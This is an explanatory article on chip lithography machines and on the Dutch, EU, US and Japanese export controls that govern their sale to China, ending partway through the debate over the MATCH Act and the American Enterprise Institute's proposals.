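# Export controls on chip lithography machines and their sale to China

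## What lithography machines do and who makes them

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, the discs that chipmakers later cut into chips. Every chip factory, or "fab", needs these machines, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes most of them and all of the most advanced kind. Governments that want to limit who can make advanced chips have therefore concentrated on these machines. They mainly use export controls, which require a company to get a licence before shipping certain goods abroad. The Dutch government has kept the most advanced machines out of China since 2019, but ASML has continued to sell many older ones there under narrower rules. In April 2026, members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act, a bill that would stop much of the trade in older machines too. The dispute over the bill depends largely on how well older machines can replace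 the newest ones, which is a question of both optics and factory costs.

### How a machine prints one layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and a fab makes each one with much the same cycle of steps, which ASML describes in the *Strategic report* section of its 2025 annual report. The fab lays a film of material on the wafer and coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. The lithography machine then sends light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer, and its optics shrink the image and focus it on the resist. After printing one patch, the machine shifts the wafer and prints the next. The fab bakes and develops the resist, which fixes the pattern and leaves parts of the film bare, then etches those parts away with reactive gases. It may also bombard the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties. It then strips off the remaining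 resist and starts on the next layer.

The whole journey from blank wafer to finished chips can take six months. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, counts more than 80 lithography steps for a modern 7 nm logic chip in its April 2026 report *The Lithography Loophole*. (Logic chips compute; memory chips store.)

### The resolution formula

The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

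CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of that feature, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 accounts for everything else in the process, and its physical limit is 0.25, according to ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA*. Fabs lower k1 towards that limit by adjusting how the light falls on the mask and by distorting the mask pattern in advance so that the printed image comes out right.

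Immersion machines are the best of the older kind of lithography machine. They use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm, produced by an argon fluoride laser, and have a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Without the water, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, an NA above 1 would be impossible. The water raises the NA to 1.35. At the minimum k1 of 0.25, the resolution limit is therefore 0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35, or about 36 nm. ASML quotes 38 nm for its immersion machines, which implies a k1 of 0.27, so there is hardly any room left to lower it. A "dry" machine at the same wavelength has an NA below 1 and could never get under 48 nm.

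An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine uses light of 13.5 nm. The standard models have an NA of 0.33, so their resolution limit is 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 10 nm. The product directory Environmental Expert's *ASML Veldhoven* gives their actual resolution as 13 nm, which corresponds to a k1 of 0.32. EUV optics gather much less light than immersion optics, but the wavelength is 14 times shorter, which more than compensates. ASML's newest EUV machines raise the NA to 0.55, which lowers the limit to about 6 nm.

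The shorter wavelength is hard to work with. Nearly every material, including the glass in lenses, absorbs EUV light, so the machine steers the light with ultrasmooth mirrors inside a vacuum. A laser makes the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second.

### Multiple patterning, overlay and yield

A fab without EUV machines can still get below 38 nm if it splits one layer over several exposures. This is multiple patterning. The 38 nm figure describes a row of equal lines and gaps, each 38 nm wide, so the lines repeat every 76 nm. Suppose that a layer needs lines twice as dense, one every 38 nm. The simplest method has four steps:

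1. Engineers divide the pattern between two masks, with every second line on each, so that neither mask has lines closer than 76 nm.
2. The fab coats the wafer with resist, exposes the first mask, and etches those lines into a temporary film, narrowing them as it does so.
3. It coats the wafer again and exposes the second mask, so that the new lines fall midway between the old ones.
4. A second etch completes the pattern in the temporary film, and a last one carries it down into the material beneath.

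It is hard to place the new lines exactly midway between the existing ones. Overlay, measured in nanometres, is how precisely one printed pattern lines up with another. If the lines and gaps in this example are each 19 nm wide, an overlay error of 2.5 nm leaves a gap of 16.5 nm on one side of a line and 21.5 nm on the other. An error of 0.9 nm leaves gaps of 18.1 and 19.9 nm. Chips printed with single exposures also need good overlay, because a wire has to meet the contact beneath it, but multiple patterning requires precise alignment within a single layer as well.

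Every additional exposure also takes another mask, more machine time and another pass through coating, developing and etching. ASML's product page says its TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi immersion machine handles 330 wafers an hour. On a layer that needs four exposures, its output drops to about 82 wafers an hour, against 220 for a current EUV machine that prints the layer once. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that about a dozen layers of a 7 nm chip need two or four exposures each on immersion machines, which adds 12 to 36 exposures per wafer. It also estimates that Chinese fabs spend one and a half to two times as many machine hours on each wafer as TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, does with EUV. The machine-hour estimate is a rough calculation from public figures, and nobody outside the fabs can check it closely.

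More steps also mean more defects. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If each extra pass ruined one chip in a hundred (an invented rate), 12 extra passes would leave 89 per cent of the chips that would otherwise have worked, and 36 would leave 70 per cent. The fab pays for the whole wafer either way, so each working chip costs more as yield falls. A company that can buy EUV machines has little reason to accept this higher cost for its finest layers, but one that cannot may accept it anyway, particularly if its customers have no other supplier.

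### Which chips need which machines

A node is a generation of chipmaking, and its name is a label rather than a measurement. EUV machines with a resolution of 13 nm print chips of the 7 nm and 5 nm nodes, which would be impossible if the names were literal.

Chipmakers choose a machine for each layer of a chip. Even on advanced chips, they print most layers with DUV machines and keep EUV for the finest. At 28 nm, a common choice for car electronics, a single immersion exposure can print the finest layers, and dry machines can print much of the rest. Many chips need only less advanced machines. ASML estimates that around two-thirds of the components in the latest smartphones are made on machines from its PAS 5500 line, which dates from the early 1990s.

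At about 20 nm and below, immersion machines need multiple patterning for the tightest layers. A fab can make 7 nm chips either with immersion machines and multiple patterning or with EUV. The big chipmakers rely on EUV for the 5 nm and 3 nm generations, which include the leading AI processors.

DRAM, a computer's working memory, needs finer and finer lines, and its makers use immersion machines and, increasingly, EUV. ASML reported that they adopted more EUV in 2025. AI systems need large amounts of DRAM. NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off, gains capacity by stacking memory cells vertically. Tall stacks and warped wafers are a particular problem in NAND production, and ASML offers dry machines with options to deal with them.

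The same immersion machine can be used to make 28 nm car chips or 7 nm AI processors, and ASML markets the NXT:1980Fi for both advanced and mature nodes. Moving from 28 nm to 7 nm also takes other equipment and considerable process work. Still, a buyer's declared purpose is weak evidence of what the machine could do, and much of the argument over export rules is about this problem.

### The makers and their prices

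ASML makes every EUV machine in the world. The American Enterprise Institute also credits it with 90 per cent of immersion shipments, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts its share of the whole lithography market at about 83 per cent. Two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, hold most of the rest. According to MarketsandMarkets' *Photolithography Equipment Market*, only Nikon of the two sells immersion machines. Canon sells dry machines that use longer wavelengths, for less demanding layers.

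The reason for Nikon's small share of the immersion market is disputed. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous writer who claims 30 years in the field, contends that Nikon's immersion machines are as good as ASML's, but that advanced fabs still will not buy them because control over the machine's specification matters more than quality. ASML's 90 per cent share is equally consistent with this explanation and with ASML's machines being better.

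ASML's *Financial performance* records sales of 327 lithography machines in 2025, of which 48 were EUV and 279 DUV. Tom's Hardware counts 131 immersion machines among the DUV total. An EUV machine costs $150–400 million, according to the American Enterprise Institute. In the third quarter of 2026 ASML took €4.1 billion for 17 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), or about €240 million each. Immersion machines cost roughly a third as much. Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)* gives immersion sales of €9.67 billion for 2024, or about €75 million for each of that year's 129 machines, though prices vary between older and newer models.

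### ASML's immersion range

ASML launched the NXT series, which includes its current immersion machines, in 2008 and designed it around double patterning, which needs speed and close alignment. The models that recur in disputes over China start with the NXT:1970Ci, which officials and reporters usually shorten to NXT:1970i, and the related NXT:1965Ci. ASML's page *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* describes that model as a machine for nodes below 20 nm.

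The NXT:1980Di followed in 2015. From that model to the NXT:2050i, the NA has stayed at 1.35 and the resolution at 38 nm. Speed and, above all, overlay have improved, so export rules use overlay to distinguish immersion machines. The table gives the overlay of the main models. "One machine" means that the same machine prints both patterns, and "matched" means that two different machines do.

| Model | Overlay | What ASML sells it for |
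|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 nm on one machine, 2.5 nm matched | Multiple patterning at advanced nodes |
| NXT:1980Fi | 2.5 nm matched | Mid-critical layers, advanced and mature nodes |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm on one machine | Advanced logic and DRAM |
| NXT:2050i | 1.0 nm on one machine, about 1.5 nm matched | Advanced logic and DRAM |
| NXT:2100i | 0.9 nm on one machine, 1.3 nm matched | Closer matching with EUV machines |

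The NXT:2000i figure and the single-machine figure for the NXT:2050i come from Raaijmakers's *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer*. The other numbers come from product pages such as ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* and *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i*. The numbers depend on the test used. CDRinfo's *ASML Ships New TWINSCAN NXT Immersion Lithography Platform* (2015) reports that ASML announced an overlay of 1.2 nm on one machine when it launched the NXT:1980Di, while the current product page gives 1.6 nm across the full wafer. A gap of 0.4 nm is large when a legal limit may fall between two models. The newest machine in the range, the NXT:2150i, improves overlay again.

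### Servicing

A lithography machine needs adjustment and maintenance for as long as it runs. Its light pulses warm the optics, and temperature shifts of a few thousandths of a degree can distort the image enough to spoil chips. Actuators correct much of this distortion during printing, software adjusts the settings using measurements from finished wafers, and engineers do the rest of the work. The American Enterprise Institute reports that the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months and that ASML often provides it on site in China.

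Customers also buy spare parts and upgrades that raise speed or tighten overlay. According to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*, upgrade packages can bring any NXT machine to "the latest technology". This is the seller's description, but if it is roughly right, a machine's overlay at delivery does not determine what it can do five years later.

Service and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion worldwide in 2025, a quarter of its revenue. About 95 per cent of the machines it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. ASML aims to keep the PAS 5500, one of its oldest models, running until at least 2035 by redesigning electronic parts that suppliers no longer make.

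### The Chinese companies

Five Chinese names recur in the debate, four of them chipmakers and one a chip designer.

- SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), in Shanghai, is China's largest contract chipmaker and sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without a single EUV machine.
- Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company in Shenzhen, designs the Ascend line of AI processors and is SMIC's principal customer.
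- Hua Hong, also in Shanghai, is a smaller contract chipmaker whose business has rested mainly on older nodes.
- CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), in Hefei, is the country's main producer of DRAM.
- YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies), in Wuhan, makes NAND flash.

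## How export rules apply to a lithography machine

When one of these companies orders a machine from ASML, Dutch law applies first because the machine is exported from the Netherlands. US law may also apply, since the US government claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make with American parts, software or equipment. Both governments classify immersion machines by the same resolution and overlay thresholds. The Dutch licence requirement covers every destination outside the EU, while much of US law depends on who the buyer is and what it plans to make.

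### The Dutch licence

An EU regulation of 2021 governs exports of dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with possible military uses. Its Annex I lists the goods that need a licence to leave the EU from any member state. Article 9 allows a member state to require licences for other goods for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Dutch government has used it for chipmaking equipment.

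In both cases the company applies for a licence in its own country. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023), a Dutch exporter applies to Customs, and the trade minister is responsible. The Dutch rule requires no licence to move a machine to another EU country. The application form from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, can also be used for a trial application, so a company can find out whether it is likely to get a licence before it commits to a delivery.

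Annex I already covered EUV machines, because it lists lithography machines with a wavelength below 193 nm. ASML therefore needed a licence to fill an order from a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, and the Dutch government granted one in 2018. The licence expired in mid-2019, before ASML shipped the machine. American officials had been urging the Dutch to stop the sale, and the government did not renew the licence. It never announced a formal ban on EUV exports to China, but it has not approved any such exports since, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine there.

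Immersion machines needed no licence under the same list because of how it calculated resolution. Annex I also covered machines able to print features of 45 nm or less, but its formula set k1 at 0.35. That gives an immersion machine a resolution of 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or 50 nm, even though fabs were using such machines to print 38 nm lines. Changing the list was difficult because Annex I follows lists that some 40 states, including Russia, agree by consensus. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan instead reached an understanding in talks in Washington in January 2023. None of them published the terms, and each wrote its own rules afterwards.

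The Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, published the Dutch rule, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), on 30 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. ASML confirmed that it would need licences for the NXT:2000i and all later immersion models, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) justifies the rule on the grounds that advanced chips can make a key contribution to some military applications and that the country's leading position in the equipment gives it an extra responsibility. The same statement describes the measure as country-neutral. The rule does require a licence for a machine going to Taiwan just as for one going to China, but the destination matters when the minister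 decides whether to grant it. Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, reported at the time that the government would stop exports to risky countries such as China.

The 2023 order did not cover the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. According to Computable, ASML could export and service such machines without a Dutch licence until September 2024. An order of 2 September 2024 (Staatscourant, 2024) ended this on 7 September, the day after its publication. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) says that officials assess applications case by case and that the measure is "not an export ban".

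From 1 April 2025, the licence requirement also covered some measuring and inspection equipment, which the Dutch government's *Klever* (2025) describes as a very limited number of goods and technologies. On 15 November 2025, the EU added much of the Dutch list to Annex I, including the entry for the NXT:2000i and later machines. The entry for the NXT:1970i and 1980i stayed on the national list. A Dutch minister can change that entry by an order that takes effect the next day, as in September 2024, but only the EU can remove a machine from Annex I.

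### The overlay limits

The newest Dutch text is Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). It applies to a lithography machine that meets all three of these conditions:

- a light source with a wavelength of 193 nm or more;
- a resolution of 45 nm or less, calculated with a k1 of 0.25;
- a maximum overlay above 1.50 nm and no higher than 2.40 nm, measured between two patterns that the same machine prints.

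Immersion machines meet the second condition, but dry machines cannot. The third condition separates the older immersion machines from the newer ones, which now fall under the EU entry.

| Machine | Overlay on one machine | Dutch licence needed since | Dutch or EU entry | US entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | No limit applies | Before 2019 | 3B001 (EU) | 3B001.f.1 |
| NXT:2000i and later | 1.50 nm or less | 1 September 2023 | 3B501.f.1.b (EU) | 3B001.f.1 |
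| NXT:1970i and 1980i | Above 1.50, up to 2.40 nm | 7 September 2024 | 3B801.f.6 (Dutch) | 3B993.f.1 |
| Older immersion machines | Above 2.40 nm | Not needed | None | None specific |
| Dry machines | No limit applies | Not needed | None | None specific |

The 1.50 nm limit falls between the 1.6 nm that ASML now gives for the NXT:1980Di and the 1.4 nm of the NXT:2000i. If the law had used the 1.2 nm that ASML announced when it launched the NXT:1980Di, that machine would have been in the stricter class. The law's word "maximum" fits the 1.6 nm figure better.

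The order also requires a licence for specially designed parts and accessories, for software specially designed for the use of the listed machines, and for the technology required to use them. "Use" in EU export law includes installation, maintenance and repair. These entries are the legal basis for controlling service on the NXT:1970i and 1980i in China. A separate entry covers equipment that raises the number of wafers a listed machine handles by at least 1 per cent over any period. On a machine that prints 330 wafers an hour, that is just over three wafers an hour, so practically every speed upgrade needs a licence. No similar entry covers upgrades that improve overlay, so a company would have to check those against the entries for parts, software and technology.

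Some of the other items are directly relevant to multiple patterning. The order lists systems that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm, if they are built into the resist-coating equipment or can switch wavelength quickly. It also lists systems that find defects of 21 nm or smaller, and software that optimises patterns on DUV masks. A fab that already has immersion machines could still lose access to the tools that help it align four exposures.

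### When US law reaches a Dutch machine

The US rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. A licence requirement can apply only to an item that is "subject to" these regulations. BIS's *Part 734*, in the version current on 7 April 2026, defines which items are, including every item in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is. A foreign-made machine becomes subject to the regulations by one of two routes, but that does not by itself mean that the exporter needs a licence.

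One route is the de minimis rule, under which a foreign-made machine sold to China is subject to US rules if controlled American parts and bundled software make up more than 25 per cent of its value. A €75 million machine containing €15 million of controlled American parts has a share of 20 per cent, so it is not covered under this test. If it contains €20 million of those parts, the share is 27 per cent and US rules apply.

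In several cases BIS has removed the 25 per cent allowance altogether. These are the ones that matter for lithography:

- For an immersion machine with overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm, there is no minimum if the machine is for making advanced logic chips, unless the country of first export has put such machines on its own control list.
- For an EUV machine or a newer immersion machine going to China, one controlled American chip inside is enough, unless the shipment falls under an exemption from the licence requirement.
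- For most other chipmaking equipment, including the older immersion machines, one such chip is also enough if the buyer is an Entity List fab with a special marking, or if the exporter knows that the fab will make advanced logic or DRAM.

A lithography machine is full of electronics, so a toolmaker can hardly avoid the last two conditions unless it redesigns its control systems.

The second route, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how an item was made, not on the value of its American content. A foreign-made item can be subject to US rules if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment, including test equipment, is itself such a product. For listed fabs, BIS extends the rule to some machines that merely contain an item from such a plant. For example, a Taiwanese factory may use American etching tools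 to make a control chip that a European company puts into its machine. If the machine is for a fab with the special marking, US rules can apply to it even though no American company supplied any part of it.

### What needs a US licence

BIS introduced its main controls on Chinese chipmaking in October 2022 and has amended them repeatedly. The first version focused on what a fab makes. A company needs a licence to send any item subject to US rules to a Chinese facility that it knows makes advanced chips. BIS defined these as logic chips that are of the 16 or 14 nm generation or below or have non-planar transistors, NAND flash with at least 128 layers, and DRAM of 18 nm or less. It has since redefined the DRAM limit by cell size and density. The rule applies to each facility separately, so a company can have one fab under these controls and another outside them. BIS adopted a presumption of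 denial for Chinese-owned facilities, meaning that it refuses applications unless there is a strong reason to approve them. It said it would decide case by case for foreign-owned ones.

The October 2022 rules also required "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence before helping a Chinese fab make advanced chips, even when every part and tool was foreign. Toolmakers withdrew American staff from affected fabs within days, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers while it assessed the rules. BIS has since exempted individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, including the Netherlands, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer.

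*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (BIS, October 2023) added the overlay classes to the US equipment list. It also removed the de minimis allowance for the NXT:1970i and 1980i when they were destined for advanced logic fabs. At the time, the Dutch rule covered machines only from the NXT:2000i up, so US law controlled Dutch machines that Dutch law did not. An older BIS text of the paragraph removing the allowance lists only Japan as having its own controls. The current version also lists the Netherlands and dates the Dutch controls on the two models to 9 September 2024, two days later than the Dutch order implies. Since then, ASML has applied to the Dutch government instead of BIS for licences to ship these machines.

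The next large change was a rule in the Federal Register (2024), which took effect on 2 December 2024, although exporters had until the end of the month to comply with many of the equipment changes. It created the direct product rule for advanced equipment going to China and another for fabs that BIS marks with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. The Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that need a licence to receive items subject to US rules. Huawei has been on it since May 2019 and SMIC since December 2020. The December 2024 rule also moved the looser class of immersion machines to the new entry 3B993.

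The direct product rule for Footnote 1, an older marking that applies to Huawei, covers an item that the exporter knows a fab will use to produce any component that Huawei orders. Read literally, this may include a lithography machine that SMIC will use to print Huawei's processors, if the machine is a direct product of the specified American technology. Part 734 has no exemption from this rule for Dutch or Japanese exporters.

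### The exemption for allies

The rules for advanced equipment and for Footnote 5 fabs do contain such an exemption. CustomsMobile's *Countries Excluded From Certain Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment License Requirements* reproduces the official list, which includes the Netherlands and most of the rest of Europe, as well as Canada, Australia and Japan. South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and Malaysia are not on it, so a toolmaker that ships from a factory in one of them may need an American licence where ASML does not.

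The Dutch government decides on ASML machines that leave the Netherlands, and BIS decides on what comes from the United States or falls outside the exemption. The US government grants that exemption at its discretion, and the MATCH Act would take much of this discretion away. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister told parliament the Act might leave ASML unable to do business in China at all.

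### Subsidiaries of listed firms

The Entity List names particular legal entities, so a subsidiary that is a separate company does not automatically share its parent's listing. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions through its "Affiliates Rule" to any foreign company that listed parties own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). On 10 November 2025, BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China.

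In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the rule's suspension until 10 January 2027. BIS gave no policy reason, but Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects the date with the US-China trade truce, under which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth exports. The law firm also notes that BIS has not repealed the rule and can bring it back without further notice.

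The suspended 50 per cent rule could have a considerable effect on chip fabs, because many of them are joint ventures. In a hypothetical fab, a listed firm with a Footnote 5 marking holds 10 per cent and an ordinary listed firm holds 40 per cent. Neither controls the fab alone. Under the suspended rule, their shares would be added together to reach 50 per cent, and the Footnote 5 restrictions would apply to the whole fab because one owner has the marking. For the fab to be restricted now, BIS would have to list it by name, or an exporter would have to know that it makes advanced chips. Part 734 of the regulations still contains the 50 per cent wording, even though the rule is suspended.

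### Japan's list

Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list on 23 July 2023. They include immersion lithography machines, which Nikon makes, and equipment for other production steps. Like the Dutch rule, the Japanese rule applies to all regions, but exporters can use simpler licences for some 40 friendly countries, which do not include China. BIS accepted in October 2023 that Japan already controlled machines in the wider overlay class. Nikon therefore needed a national licence to export such machines more than 13 months before ASML did. Japanese exporters apply to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The American exemption for allies works for Japan much as it does for the Netherlands.

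### Six shipments

The answers below are current as of early December 2026. The Dutch and US governments decide individual cases largely in private, so the likely answers are based on the rules, ASML's statements and the outcomes of earlier applications.

The Dutch government decides whether an EUV machine can be exported to China, under Annex I of the EU regulation, and it refuses for every Chinese fab. The buyer's intended node does not matter in practice, because nobody buys an EUV machine to make chips that an immersion machine can print in one exposure. The US government would also object and has several ways to do so, but it has not needed them since 2019.

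If SMIC ordered an NXT:2050i, ASML would have to apply to the Dutch government for a licence, because the machine's overlay of 1.0 nm puts it well inside the stricter class. The government would almost certainly refuse. In late 2023 it partly revoked a licence that ASML already held for NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines, which affected a few customers in China. In January 2024 ASML executives said on an earnings call that they expected no licences that year to ship the NXT:2000 and later models to China, as quoted in Mint's *US-China tech war*. SMIC is also on the Entity List, but this adds little because a Dutch refusal alone would block the sale.

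**An NXT:1980i for a listed fab that makes advanced chips.** ASML needed no Dutch licence to ship this machine until September 2024, although from late 2023 it might have needed an American one. The Dutch government now decides, and it would probably refuse, because its stated aim is to prevent the uncontrolled supply of equipment for advanced chips and this buyer is known to make them. A refusal is less certain than for an NXT:2050i, since the Dutch assess each case and do not apply the US Entity List as their own. The Footnote 5 rules also give BIS authority on paper, but the exemption for allies leaves the decision with the Dutch.

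If the same machine is going to a fab that makes only mature chips, ASML still needs a Dutch licence, because the requirement depends on the machine. The Dutch government would probably grant it, and ASML's continuing sales of such machines to China are consistent with that. The special US rule for this class of machine does not apply because the chips are not advanced, so the ordinary 25 per cent allowance for US content remains.

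The rules are weakest after delivery. If the fab later moves the machine to a 7 nm line, an exporter that had no reason to suspect this would still have shipped lawfully. The US standard is "knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen. US law requires a company to follow up warning signs, but this does not help if the company never gets the relevant information.

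**A spare part for a machine already in China.** Whether ASML needs a Dutch licence depends on which machine the part is for. It needs one for a part specially designed for an NXT:1980i, even if it sold the machine years before the rule existed. It doesn't need one for a dry machine's parts or for a standard component that fits many kinds of equipment. The Dutch government will probably approve a part for an NXT:1980i in a mature-node fab. Its decision is harder to predict for an advanced fab, because a refusal may shut down a machine that the government once allowed ASML to sell freely.

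American-made parts remain subject to US rules wherever ASML stores them, and ASML makes many of its light sources in San Diego. Sending such a part to an advanced Chinese fab requires a licence from BIS, which reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The exemption for Dutch machines does not cover these parts. A single repair can require a Dutch licence for one component and an American licence for another, plus any Dutch licence needed for the software and technical instructions the engineer brings. If any one of these licences is missing, the fab can lose the use of the machine.

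**An immersion machine for a Korean-owned fab in China.** Samsung makes NAND in Xian, and SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM in Wuxi. Neither the Dutch nor the EU list exempts these fabs, so ASML needs a Dutch licence to export any machine in the two controlled classes to them. The Dutch government would probably grant one for an NXT:1980i. The American rules are more complicated, partly because a fab needs American etching and deposition tools to use a new lithography machine.

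In 2023 BIS gave Samsung's and SK Hynix's fabs in China a standing authorisation to receive certain controlled American equipment without individual licences, according to The Standard's *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks*. It revoked the authorisation in 2025, then granted the companies an annual licence for 2026. BIS also said in 2025 that it did not intend to license upgrades or expansion at foreign-owned fabs in China. But in 2026 the companies confirmed that they were upgrading their plants there in consultation with the US government, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*. Samsung says it is not adding capacity. Reuters could not establish how far BIS had licensed the equipment.

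*US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026) reports that by November the US government was holding back approval for American tools at SK Hynix's Dalian plant. The delay put pressure on the company's planned investment in New York, which faced a year-end deadline for tax incentives. A replacement machine that keeps an existing line running has a fair chance of approval from both governments. A machine for a more advanced line depends on Washington, whose decision may have as much to do with investment in the United States as with chip technology.

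## The case for a wider ban, and the MATCH Act

The Dutch and US governments can already block most sales of immersion machines to China, but they decide case by case, and the Dutch still seem to approve machines for fabs that make only mature chips. The MATCH Act would end those sales. If the Netherlands and Japan refused to adopt the same ban, the US government would impose it on their companies.

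Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026) lists ten original cosponsors, five from each party, including John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China. Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer introduced a Senate version on 13 April. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres make the most detailed argument for a wider ban in the April report of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI).

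### Why the sponsors want to stop immersion sales

The argument begins with how few companies make lithography machines. An AI processor depends on hundreds of suppliers in dozens of countries, and Fedasiuk and Torres regard lithography as the most concentrated part of that network. They see memory and advanced packaging (which joins processor and memory in one module) as bottlenecks for Chinese AI chips too, but they think logic chip manufacturing matters most and is the hardest to replicate. If the Dutch and Japanese governments stopped immersion sales, no other supplier could replace ASML and Nikon at the same quality. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, endorsed the MATCH Act on similar grounds. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) quotes the group calling DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain."

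The industry's concentration makes a ban practical. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what Chinese fabs do with the older machines. The MATCH Act's sponsors argue that machines sold for mature chips end up making AI processors. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips in 2022 without an EUV machine, so it must have used immersion machines for the finest layers. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that SMIC now uses its DUV machines to make processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950. It also cites an estimate that China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340.

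Fedasiuk and Torres blame much of this on timing. Chinese chipmakers had almost two years to stockpile between the American controls of October 2022 and the Dutch licence requirement for the NXT:1980i. They calculate that Chinese buyers took about 90 immersion machines in 2024, enough by their rough estimate for several million 7 nm-class wafers. In December 2024 BIS restricted software that reconfigures DUV machines for multiple patterning. Fedasiuk and Torres consider this restriction useful but insufficient, because Chinese engineers have reportedly kept building their own tools for the job.

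The AEI report says that SMIC has been testing an immersion machine designed for 28 nm chips and using it for 7 nm, but the article it cites is about a Chinese-made machine. If the account is right, a fab can use a 28 nm machine to make 7 nm chips, but the trial isn't evidence that anyone diverted a Dutch machine. SMIC's 7 nm output is better evidence that imported machines make advanced chips. It doesn't show how many of those machines SMIC bought for mature lines and moved later, and the report gives no count.

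The sponsors also object to controls that depend on the buyer's name. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Ricketts complains of "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions that Beijing easily bypasses using front companies." The Entity List leaves out many subsidiaries, and BIS has suspended the rule that would have covered them automatically. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, lawmakers also want to control whole companies because a company can buy equipment for an old fab and later move it to an advanced one.

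This objection applies more to American tools than to Dutch lithography machines. The Netherlands requires a licence for an NXT:1980i whoever the buyer is, so a front company needs one just as SMIC does. It might still get one if Dutch officials believed its account of what it planned to make. It would need no Dutch licence for the oldest immersion machines, those with an overlay above 2.40 nm.

The last argument is commercial. American toolmakers have had to give up sales in China that allied companies could still make. Ricketts says that this "puts American companies last", and according to the press release, Chinese buyers have obtained from allied firms tools and servicing that American firms may not sell. MeriTalk quotes Moolenaar on the need for "a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers". Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington,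 says in the senators' release that such differences between countries' rules also undermine the controls. If a Chinese fab can buy an etching tool from a Japanese company but not from an American one, the American company loses the order and the fab still gets its tool.

The level-playing-field argument is about etching, deposition and similar equipment, where Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker, competes with Tokyo Electron. It supports aligning the rules for those tools, but it adds little to the case for banning immersion lithography machines, because there is hardly any American lithography company to protect. American toolmakers would not necessarily sell more in China after an alignment either, since the bill tightens American controls too.

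Moolenaar gives ASML a self-interested reason to accept the ban. IO+ quotes him as saying that China will use the machines to build up its own industry and "ultimately push ASML and others out of the market," which would make ASML's Chinese sales temporary anyway. But ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

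### The American Enterprise Institute's three proposals

Fedasiuk and Torres recommend three measures to accompany the MATCH Act. The first is to control lithography machines based on what they can do, regardless of what the buyer says it will make with them. BIS would set limits on measurable properties such as aperture, wavelength and overlay, and control any machine beyond those limits. Officials would no longer have to prove that an exporter knew about a planned misuse. The measure would not cover DUV machines that a fab could not adapt for advanced chips.

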